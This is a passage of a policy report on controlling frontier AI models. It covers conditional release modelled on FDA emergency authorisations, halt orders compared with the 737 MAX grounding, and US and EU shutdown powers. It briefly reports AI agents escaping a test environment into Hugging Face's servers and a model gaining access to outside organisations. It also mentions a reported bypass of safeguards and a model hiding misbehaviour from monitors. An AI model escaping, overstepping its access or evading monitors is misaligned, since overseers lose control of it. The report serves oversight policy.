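Keeping the group small lowers the risk that an attacker gains access. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker use its access. The chance that at least one does so is 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. A government may also want to keep the list of partners secret so that attackers don't know whom to target. The criteria for joining can still be published, and could cover how many people rely on the organisation's software, how fast it can produce patches and how well it protects its accounts. Organisations could then qualify before a warning arrives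 instead of losing time to it afterwards.

### Who is left out

Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by size protects the most people per organisation, but it excludes nearly every local hospital and water company. These smaller organisations benefit when a large supplier patches its products, provided that they install the patch. The executive order directs CISA to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities easier access to security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. A hospital with one computer technician has little use for a model that finds 400 flaws. It would gain more from a shared team that installs patches or isolates old equipment that nobody can patch.

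For organisations outside the United States, access depends on the US government as well as the developer. On 12 June, ten days after Anthropic had announced partners in more than 15 countries, the US government ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available. A foreign government that relies on staged access should therefore also arrange to receive the findings, which remain useful if access to the model is withdrawn.

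Open-source maintainers have a different problem, because the programme gives them more work. Anthropic's April commitments included 25 times as much in model credits as in donations to open-source groups. If each of the roughly 4,500 unpatched reports needed ten hours of skilled work, the total would be 45,000 hours, or about 25 people for a year, which is a modest cost for a large developer or a government. Maintainers would still have to check outsiders' patches, so the funding should also pay for their time. Any developer that plans a head start for defenders could hire the people who will write patches before it sends the first report.

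### Why biology is harder

Anthropic expects the same problem with other abilities that help both attackers and defenders. The most worrying are in biology, where a head start of weeks would achieve much less. Software authors can copy a patch to a million machines at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered. Operation Warp Speed took 213 days from its announcement to the first dose outside trials. Even if defenders had a 60-day head start, attackers would have had five months before that first dose, and far longer before most people were vaccinated.

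Looking for weaknesses is also riskier in biology than in software. A defender who finds a software flaw can usually remove it within weeks, but using a model to work out how to make a more dangerous virus creates knowledge that could leak, and there may be no countermeasure for years.

Defenders can put some biological defences in place during a short head start. Companies that make DNA to order can update the software that screens for dangerous sequences, laboratories can check whether their tests would detect an altered virus, and governments can buy masks. Vaccines and new drugs would take a year or more. Developers' leads over their rivals have recently lasted only months, so a developer that finds a dangerous biological ability in its model should plan to restrict that ability to vetted researchers indefinitely.

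## Permitting use on conditions

A developer that opens a model only to vetted users has attached conditions to its use. American law has had a formal procedure for doing this with medical products, the emergency use authorisation, since 2004. It lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow temporary use of a product on less evidence than full approval needs, and the FDA can withdraw the authorisation at any time. The FDA issued more than 400 of these authorisations in the first eighteen months of Covid-19. Some of its fast decisions held up and others did not, so they are a useful guide for anyone who has to decide within weeks how people may use a new AI model.

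### How the authorisation works

Congress created the power in the Project BioShield Act of 2004, after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. It was thinking mainly of biological attacks and wanted the government to be able to use medicines before testing was finished. *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), a short history from the Food and Drug Law Institute, describes sparing use until 2020. The largest effort before then was against the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, with 22 authorisations.

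FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) explains the steps. The secretary of health, defence or homeland security first has to identify an emergency or a significant threat of one. The health secretary then declares that the circumstances justify emergency use. After that, FDA can authorise a product if it meets four tests:

- The threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
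- It is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

The words "may be effective" set a lower standard than full approval, which requires evidence that a product works. An approved alternative counts as unavailable if there is too little of it to meet the need.

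FDA can limit who distributes the product and who receives it. For an unapproved product, it must require monitoring and reporting of harm as far as the emergency allows, and must make sure recipients know the risks and that they can refuse. The authorisation normally lasts as long as the health secretary's declaration. FDA must review it periodically and can revoke it earlier if the product no longer meets the tests or if public safety requires it. FDA must publish its reasons for authorising or revoking.

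Companies can submit data to FDA before any emergency. FDA says it can act within hours or days if it has already reviewed enough of the data. It can also authorise a product before an emergency begins, once the health secretary has made the required declaration. The power is still in use. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* lists an August 2025 declaration about New World screwworm, a flesh-eating parasite.

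### Four decisions in 2020

| Product | Permission | Evidence at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnostic test | 4 February, a day after the complete application | The government's own validation of its test | Many laboratories could not use it, and no other test had permission until 29 February |
| Antibody tests | 16 March, with no review | Whatever the maker had collected | FDA required applications from 4 May |
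| Hydroxychloroquine | 28 March, the day of the request | Laboratory work and small clinical reports | FDA revoked permission on 15 June |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 11 December, 21 days after the application | A randomised trial of about 44,000 people | Full approval followed in August 2021 |

**The diagnostic test** came from the CDC, which had run the swine flu programme in 1976. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, describes what went wrong. The CDC made the test available to 115 laboratories. On 10 February it told FDA that ten public health laboratories were having trouble with one component, and two days later the number was 26. An FDA official who visited the CDC concluded that the design was sound but contamination during manufacture had spoiled the kits.

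The FDA's one-day decision was therefore not the main fault. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) found that the laboratory in charge had no policies or procedures for developing a test kit, and that the CDC had no quality management system covering all its laboratories. According to KQED's *CDC Report*, an internal CDC review found that laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and sent it out anyway.

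The failure did so much damage because the country had no other authorised test for 25 days. FDA dealt with test developers rather than the laboratories using the tests, and assumed that dozens of public laboratories were testing. On 21 February it learned that only seven were. Many laboratories did not know they could apply for permission to use their own tests. On 29 February FDA authorised a test from New York State and let qualified laboratories start using their own tests once they had validated them, provided they applied within 15 business days. By 11 May, 245 laboratories had told FDA that they would do so.

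This gave the country far more tests, but many were flawed. Of the first seven laboratories to use the new policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had design or validation problems. FDA later found such problems in 82 of 125 applications for laboratory-made tests. The watchdog considered the effect on public health unclear. An unreliable test may still have been better than none in early March, but that argument weakened as better tests arrived.

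**Antibody tests** look for signs of past infection, so they cannot diagnose a current one. FDA judged them less urgent and wanted its reviewers to concentrate on diagnostic tests. It let companies sell antibody tests without review if they validated the tests themselves, notified FDA and labelled them properly. By the end of April, 164 commercial tests were on the market. Some worked badly, and some companies falsely claimed that theirs could diagnose Covid-19 or had FDA's approval.

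A small difference in accuracy can decide whether such a test is useful. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had the disease, and a test detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It gives 45 correct positive results and about 48 false ones. If it wrongly flagged only 1%, it would give about ten false ones. Shah and Shuren warned of this effect in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, when they announced stricter rules on 4 May, 49 days after the original policy. FDA now gave companies ten business days to apply and recommended minimum levels of accuracy. The National Cancer Institute also tested kits independently, and by early 2021 FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for those kits lacked adequate performance data.

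**Hydroxychloroquine** was already an approved malaria drug when President Trump promoted it as a Covid-19 treatment on 19 March. Nine days later a government agency requested an emergency authorisation, and the FDA issued it the same day. The evidence, which the FDA (2020) later described in its revocation memo, included experiments on cells, a brief report on 100 Chinese patients with an unspecified comparison group, and a non-randomised French study of 20 patients. The FDA limited the authorisation to hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial.

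FDA withdrew the authorisation 79 days later, ten days after Britain's RECOVERY trial had found that the drug did not help. By then FDA's own reviewers had re-examined the laboratory studies it had relied on in March and concluded that the authorised doses were unlikely to stop the virus and that a high enough dose would be toxic. A slower review might have found this before the authorisation. BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* notes that more than six weeks passed between FDA's first safety warning and the revocation. FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* pointed out that doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine after the revocation because it remained approved for other diseases.

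### The vaccine and the published criteria

The FDA published its conditions for authorizing a COVID-19 vaccine on 6 October 2020, before any company had applied. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization* (2020) reports that opposition from the administration had delayed the conditions for several weeks. According to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020), the FDA had disclosed some of the same advice hours earlier, in papers for a meeting of its outside advisers.

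FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) required at least one large, well-designed trial that showed safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner". FDA also wanted at least five severe cases among people who had received the placebo. Companies had to follow participants for a median of two months after the last dose, to allow time for delayed harm to appear. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that this follow-up requirement made authorisation before the November election unlikely.

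Pfizer applied on 20 November. On 10 December the advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. In the main analysis, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group had fallen ill, which meant the vaccine was 95% effective.

The decision came under heavy political pressure. Mezher (2020), in *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*, describes reports that the White House chief of staff had told FDA's commissioner to authorise the vaccine before Saturday or risk losing his job, though the commissioner disputed this. The pressure probably changed the date by a few days at most, since the data already met published criteria and a senior official had expected a decision within a week of the advisers' meeting. When FDA considered hydroxychloroquine in March, there were no comparable published criteria to show that the evidence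 fell short.

People were dying during the wait for two months of follow-up. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020), Krause and Gruber, two senior FDA officials, defended strict criteria by arguing that public confidence would depend on them. Two months was also too short to answer some important questions, and FDA acknowledged that nobody yet knew how long protection would last or whether the vaccine stopped people from passing on the virus.

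Even a large trial can miss rare harm. About 18,800 people received Pfizer's vaccine in the trial. If a side effect were as rare as the paralysis linked to the 1976 vaccine, about 1 in 105,000, there would be an 84% chance that none of them had it. FDA therefore required Pfizer and everyone giving the vaccine to report serious reactions, and it expected Pfizer to continue the trial and apply for full approval.

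### Britain's rolling review

Britain authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States. Its medicines regulator used a rolling review, examining each set of data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

Suppose a company finishes four sets of data two weeks apart, and the regulator needs a week to examine each. If the regulator waits for the last set before starting, it needs another four weeks, but if it uses a rolling review, examining each set as it arrives, it needs only one more week. The regulator asks for the same evidence either way, so the rolling review saves three weeks without making the decision less reliable.

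The FDA used part of this method. It asked to receive manufacturing data at least a month before an application and to be told of any important interim result within 24 hours. It also held a public meeting of its advisers, so rolling review may not explain all nine days.

AI testers could work in much the same way. Before training ends, they can examine a developer's security, monitoring and plans for switching off access, and they can test saved versions of the model. They would still have to repeat the most important tests on the final version, because later training can change how a model behaves. In the 30-day testing plan described earlier, starting early could free several days for interpreting the results.

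### When speed did not cost reliability

FDA took 21 days to decide on the vaccine and one day to decide on hydroxychloroquine, but the extra 20 days only partly explain why the vaccine decision was more reliable. Most of the work that made it reliable happened before the application. FDA had published the criteria, a large trial had produced the evidence, and the outside advisers had a meeting date. The same-day decision on hydroxychloroquine left no time for an outside panel.

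The antibody tests show why someone other than the seller must examine at least a minimum of evidence. Many companies had supposedly validated their own products. The FDA could remove bad tests from the market afterwards, and by November 2020 it had taken 167 off its list of permitted antibody tests, but people had already been using some of them for weeks.

Follow-up data and readiness to revoke depend on each other. FDA was willing to revoke hydroxychloroquine's authorisation, but the decisive evidence came from trials that were running regardless of the authorisation. An authorisation can make such evidence harder to collect, because patients who can get a drug outside a trial have less reason to join one. FDA tried to limit this by reserving hydroxychloroquine for patients who could not enter a trial.

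The diagnostic test case adds two conditions that the vaccine case might not suggest, which are that a regulator should avoid depending on a single product and that it needs to hear directly from the people using it. Public laboratories found the test's fault within days, but FDA did not learn until 21 February how few of them were testing.

Four cases cannot prove that these conditions are sufficient. The vaccine was also exceptionally good, and the same procedure would have been much harder to make work with one that was 55% effective. But each of the other three cases lacked at least one of the conditions, which helps explain what went wrong.

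Criteria set in advance can also cause trouble if the regulator keeps changing them. By the end of May 2020, FDA had revised one of its application templates six times. Some developers had to repeat experiments because the rules changed while they waited. Of those who answered the watchdog's survey, 65% found it at least somewhat challenging to adapt. An AI agency should judge each application by the criteria in force when the developer applied, unless it discovers a new danger.

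### A draft conditional release

The table applies these conditions, with illustrative numbers, to a model that is strong at hacking and can also speed up AI research. The second column covers a release to outside defenders, much like the early stage of Project Glasswing, and the third covers the developer's own use.

| Term | Release to customers | Internal use for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted users | 50 named organisations at first | Named teams only |
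| Permitted uses | Finding and repairing flaws in systems they own or maintain | Coding and experiments, with a person approving each new training run |
| Evidence required | The 30-day test plan, an outside attack on the safeguards and a successful test of switching off access | The same tests with the safeguards off, working monitors on every agent and a rehearsed rollback |
| Reporting | Serious incidents within 24 hours, and totals of use and blocked requests each week | Every unsanctioned action by an agent within 24 hours, to embedded evaluators and one named official |
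| Expiry | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Access by anyone not on the list, a gap in the safeguards that stays open for 48 hours, a serious incident or a missing report | An escape from a test environment, a monitor that misses a planted violation or a missing report |

The permission would cover only the version the testers examined. The CDC's first test had a sound design but failed in manufacture, and an AI developer could similarly introduce a fault by updating the model after testing. The developer could make small repairs if it notified the testers, but further training that changed the model's abilities would need a new decision.

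As with the tests themselves, people with no stake in any developer should decide whether the evidence meets the criteria and publish their reasons. The developer should be allowed to tell customers what the testers examined, but not to advertise the model as officially safe. Some sellers of antibody tests gained undeserved trust by claiming FDA approval.

The FDA's test of whether an adequate alternative exists is especially useful for AI. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, had its clearest advantage in exploiting flaws, so a decision-maker could have permitted it only for working out which flaws were dangerous and left the search for new ones to ordinary models. Internal use to build a more powerful model would be harder to justify, because the developer would have to explain what urgent need the faster research would meet. Safety research might pass this test more easily.

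Limiting users and withdrawing the model quickly reduce harm more together than either does alone. Suppose one task in 100,000 ends in serious harm and customers run a million tasks a day. If withdrawal takes 79 days, as it did for hydroxychloroquine, the model causes about 790 harmful events. If limits on users cut the number of tasks to a tenth and withdrawal happens within three days, it causes about three.

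A small first group also produces follow-up data. If each of the 50 organisations runs 200 tasks a day, they complete 300,000 tasks in 30 days. If none of these causes a serious incident, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious incidents is below about 1 in 100,000 tasks. The developer could then ask to admit more organisations. If more qualify than it can admit at once, it could admit them in random order and compare incidents and repairs between those admitted first and those still waiting.

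This calculation only covers harm that somebody would notice. It could miss a model that hid its misbehaviour, or an attacker who saved a stolen exploit for later. Evidence from use therefore adds to pre-release tests but does not replace them.

On day 60 the permission should lapse unless the decision-maker renews it based on the new evidence. Customers may depend on the model by then, which would make it hard to let the permission expire, so each organisation should show at the start that it can return to an older model. When the FDA revoked hydroxychloroquine's authorisation, it let patients who had already started treatment continue if their doctors thought it necessary. A hospital halfway through a repair might need a similar exception for a few days, unless the model itself had become dangerous.

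### Why a developer would apply

Emergency use authorisation works partly because a company is not allowed to sell a new medicine without permission. The authorisation lets it sell sooner, which gives it a strong reason to provide data and accept conditions. AI developers can mostly release or use a model unless someone stops them. The same procedure would usually delay them, and a company that disliked the terms could choose not to apply.

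A legislature could reverse the default for a small class of models, so that deploying one required either full clearance or a conditional release. The class would have to stay small. The FDA's microbiology reviewers normally handled about 100 applications for tests a year, but in the spring of 2020 they received more than 100 emergency requests a month, and one lead reviewer estimated that 80% needed revision. An AI agency that tried to examine every minor update would probably have the same problem, with fewer experts.

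Without such a law, governments and customers can still give developers a reason to seek conditional release. On 16 March 2020, the FDA let commercial manufacturers of diagnostic tests start selling before they applied for authorisation. Most still applied first, and one manufacturer that had not told the watchdog that insurers would not pay for its test. Authorised tests also qualified for protection against some lawsuits. For AI, government departments could agree to buy only models released on these terms, and insurers could ask hospitals and banks to do the same.

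Such incentives would not reach everyone. By 4 May, when FDA's review of commercial antibody tests was still voluntary, just over half of the tests had not entered it. The companies with the weakest products had the least reason to come forward. Incentives would also have little effect on purely internal use, where the developer has no customers to satisfy.

Legal protection is the riskiest incentive to copy. Congress gave makers of emergency medical products a liability shield in 2005, and critics objected that it favoured industry at the expense of people who might be injured. A similar shield for AI developers could make them less careful. Any such shield should apply only while the developer meets every condition, and should come with a fund to compensate victims. The 1976 dispute over insuring swine flu vaccine makers suggests that governments should settle liability before there is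 a particular product to argue about.

Emergency medicines and AI models also put different people at risk. A patient offered an emergency medicine can refuse it, and one who takes it bears much of the risk and may gain much of the benefit. Someone whose water supply fails because an attacker misused an AI model never had that choice. Decision-makers should therefore give harm to non-users full weight when comparing benefits and risks, even if every customer has accepted the terms.

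### Models that anyone can download

None of these terms would work for a model whose weights are public. Its developer cannot check who uses it, make users report incidents or switch off copies on other people's computers, and an expiry date would have no effect. FDA could at least stop the distribution of hydroxychloroquine from the national stockpile under the emergency authorisation, but a developer cannot cut off the supply of weights that thousands of people have already copied.

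A developer that wants to publish weights could first offer the model only through its own servers for 60 or 90 days. That would allow the reporting, follow-up and withdrawal described above and give outsiders time to attack the safeguards. The developer would also need to test the model with its safeguards removed, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove them. It should decide whether to publish only after seeing those results. A good record on the developer's servers would be weak evidence for publication if it depended on blocking requests or closing accounts, since neither control works on downloaded copies.

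Open-weight models from other developers also limit how long a conditional release can be useful, because they have recently been only months behind the best closed models. If anyone can download a comparable model from day 90, restricting the first one to 50 organisations no longer keeps its capabilities from attackers, though it may still prevent accidents with that model. The decision-maker should therefore check at each renewal which other models have become available, and whether the restrictions are now mainly keeping the model from defenders.

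## Ordering a halt

A government may want to order a halt if a developer refuses to stop using or selling a dangerous model, or never agreed to any conditions. The US government ordered one in June 2026, and two of Anthropic's most capable models went offline within hours. It had no law written for the purpose, so it relied on export controls.

### What a workable order needs

Officials can prepare most of a halt order before any warning arrives. It needs:

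- a trigger, meaning an event or test result that officials defined in advance
- a route by which the evidence reaches the decision-maker within hours or days
- a named official with legal authority to give the order
- a technical way of stopping the system that staff have already tried
- a quick review by somebody other than the person who gave the order
- terms for lifting it, so the developer knows what to fix

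Officials can also apply the cost test for cheap preparations to each day of a halt. If using a dangerous system for a day would do 50 times as much harm as halting it for a day, another day's halt is worthwhile as long as the chance that the danger is real is above 2%. A report that raises the chance to 10% justifies a halt, and an investigation that lowers the chance to 1% three days later justifies ending it. Most halts at such odds would turn out to be unnecessary, so officials need a review that can end them quickly.

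### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The previous October, a Lion Air plane of the same new model had crashed soon after leaving Jakarta, killing 189. On 11 March, China and Indonesia ordered their airlines to stop flying the model. The European Union, Britain, Australia and others followed on 12 March. That day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it had found no basis for grounding the model.

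The FAA reversed its position and grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, a few hours after Canada did. Its emergency order cited refined satellite tracking of the Ethiopian Airlines flight and new evidence from the wreckage, which suggested that this crash and the earlier Lion Air crash might share a cause. Investigators had not yet read the Ethiopian flight's recorders.

The FAA could act at once because American aviation law already let its head issue emergency orders without notice, which companies could challenge in court afterwards. The FAA also knew where the planes were, since each had a registration and a known operator. Airlines had 387 worldwide, 74 of them in the United States. Aireon, a tracking company, shared the satellite data with several governments, so they did not have to rely on Boeing for the evidence.

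A government could create similar conditions for AI. It would need a register of where each frontier model runs, including the cloud companies that host it and the developer's internal systems that use it, and records of the model's activity that the developer cannot edit or withhold. Embedded evaluators could provide some of these records if their terms let them warn an official directly.

The halt was much slower when counted from the first crash, Lion Air's, which happened 135 days before the US order. After that crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the planes fly while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA already had the legal power to ground the planes, but nobody had decided beforehand at what level of risk it would do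 so.

The FAA lifted its order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. By then Boeing had changed the software so that it no longer relied on a single sensor, the FAA had put the proposed changes out for public comment, and pilots had to take new training. In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. A 20-month halt would make less sense for a single AI model. Open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones, so anyone could probably download a comparable model long before the halt ended.

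### Eighteen days without Fable

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that Anthropic had disabled both models by midnight. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic shut them off for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. If it could have, Americans would have kept their access, including any who wanted to misuse the models.

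The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the government's concern, and that in the demonstration it had reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

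The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department lifted the order after Anthropic added safeguards. The letter lifting it was dated 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

| What an order needs | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
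|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two crashes with a possible shared cause | A reported way round the safeguards, with no agreed threshold |
| Evidence | Satellite data and wreckage, available to several governments | A demonstration whose importance the two sides disputed |
| Authority | Aviation safety law | Export law of uncertain reach |
| Technical means | Airlines kept the planes on the ground | Anthropic cut off access within hours |
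| Review | Courts, plus a long public technical review | An outside company's lawsuit, filed on day 11 |
| Terms for lifting | Published changes to software and training | More safeguards, with no criteria published beforehand |

The technical means of halting customers' access worked well. The episode did not test whether Anthropic could stop its own internal agents, and the order did not bar American citizens and permanent residents on its staff from using the models. The order would therefore have been of little use to a government worried about AI research inside the company.

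The order's legal basis was its weakest part. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The *Harvard Law Review* essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a foreigner who gets an answer from a model has received an export. The user never sees the weights or the code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

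The department's best reply may be that someone could distill the model, which means training a copycat on a huge number of its answers. But the rules on exports to foreigners inside the United States exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. That would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking every foreign user. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it.

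### Other American laws

The Defense Production Act is better suited to getting things made than to stopping them. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' and direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. A president might be able to delay a training run by claiming its computers for defence work, but this would be a novel use. The act's power to collect information is more promising. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report large training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

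Emergency economic powers let a president restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used them to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so they might cover foreign access to a model more directly than export rules do. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay describes them as a weaker legal basis than export rules, partly because the statute protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The powers would be even harder to apply to a purely domestic deployment.

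Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask a court to stop a practice that deceives customers or causes them serious injury they cannot reasonably avoid. In a 2023 settlement, the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The FTC could bring such a case against a developer that made false claims about its safeguards, but it would be much harder to bring one against a developer that used a model internally and told customers nothing about it.

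States can sue too. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over attacks by its agents. The suit came about four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Such a case may make developers more careful, but it is too slow to stop a deployment weeks away.

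### The supply-chain designation

Like any customer, a government can stop buying a product. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further with Anthropic and designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

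One of the laws involved was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed amid concern about foreign suppliers such as the Russian security company Kaspersky. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company excluded under the act has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for review. Anthropic did so on 9 March and also sued in California.

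| Date in 2026 | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Temporarily blocks a wider government ban on Claude | |
| 8 April | | Leaves the designation in force during its review |
| 19 May | | Hears the case |
| August | Finds a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the designation by 2 to 1 |

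The designation never stopped Claude's general deployment. According to MeriTalk, in April Anthropic could not win Pentagon contracts and defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work, but contractors could use it elsewhere and other agencies could keep working with the company. Losing a customer may put pressure on a developer, but a procurement power cannot make the developer switch off a model.

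The review took 200 days from Anthropic's petition to the ruling. In April the appeals court had accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. A company halted by mistake could therefore lose months of business before a court ruled, and judges might defer to the government if it cited national security. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

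Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports the Pentagon's claim that the military could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug at any time". This conflicts with several bills that would require developers to keep that ability. A halt law should specify whether the military's own systems are exempt and, if not, who may switch them off.

### The European Union

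Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had clearer powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

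Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the story of the first attempt to use these powers, over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

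*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents were taking hacking tests when they escaped, so the company could argue that the exemption applies. But the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the escape involved Hugging Face's real servers. This exclusion is difficult for the Commission to use because the act defines such testing as a way of gathering data outside a laboratory or simulation, which fits a planned trial better than an accidental escape.

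The Commission's case would be stronger if a version of the same model were already on sale in Europe, because the developer would then have continuing duties to assess and reduce serious risks. The case is more doubtful if the model is used only internally. A recital in the act, which guides its interpretation, suggests that developers' duties do not apply to internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could dispute whether AI research is essential to its next product, and the dispute might not be settled before deployment.

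The Commission has also moved slowly. News of its information requests came 73 days after its powers took effect, and it was still assessing the replies on 6 December, 126 days after that start date. Formal investigations could open that month. Even a recall would remove a model only from the European market, and the developer's American staff could keep using it.

### Proposals for a shutdown power

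The proposals in the United States differ mainly in who could give the order and when.

| Proposal | Who could order a halt | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | The state | In an emergency, if a company refuses to contain its system | Published 18 November; legislation promised for January |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | In certain emergencies, including loss of control | Introduced 23 July; in committee |
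| SAFE AI Act | The federal government, details to come | When a model poses "a serious and immediate danger" | Outline published 19 November; no bill text |
| Senate draft | The federal government | When a model is unsafe | Under negotiation in September |
| Amodei's proposal | The federal government | When a model's abilities have outrun its safety measures | Essay, November |

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes California's plan. Besides the shutdown power, the plan would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which could include research inside a developer. Lost Coast Outpost reports that developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Current law already requires a report within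 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Counsel Stack, but that deadline might not apply to a break-in that threatened only data. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is the most detailed. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and could order a slowdown before a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and activity records so that investigators could find out what happened. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists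 the bill as in committee.

The bipartisan bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. Anthropic raised enough in its November share sale to pay that fine for 11 years. A developer that thought it was weeks from a decisive lead might pay the fine rather than stop. A stronger law would let a judge enforce the order against the company's managers and the data centres that run the model.

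The SAFE AI Act would be "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could go further, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Senate draft would instead override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress passed that version, California might lose its new power soon after creating it.

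In June, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block deployment, and by November he wanted that power to cover training too. Power over training, like California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, could let a government act before a dangerous model exists. Amodei's proposal would also require outside testing, which could supply the evidence for an order to halt.

Any power to block a release also needs a rule for unfinished tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would require testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, but let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. An overworked agency would approve models by default. A law could instead extend the deadline once, for a fixed period, if testers show that they have found a serious problem or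 that the developer has withheld access.

### Objections to a shutdown power

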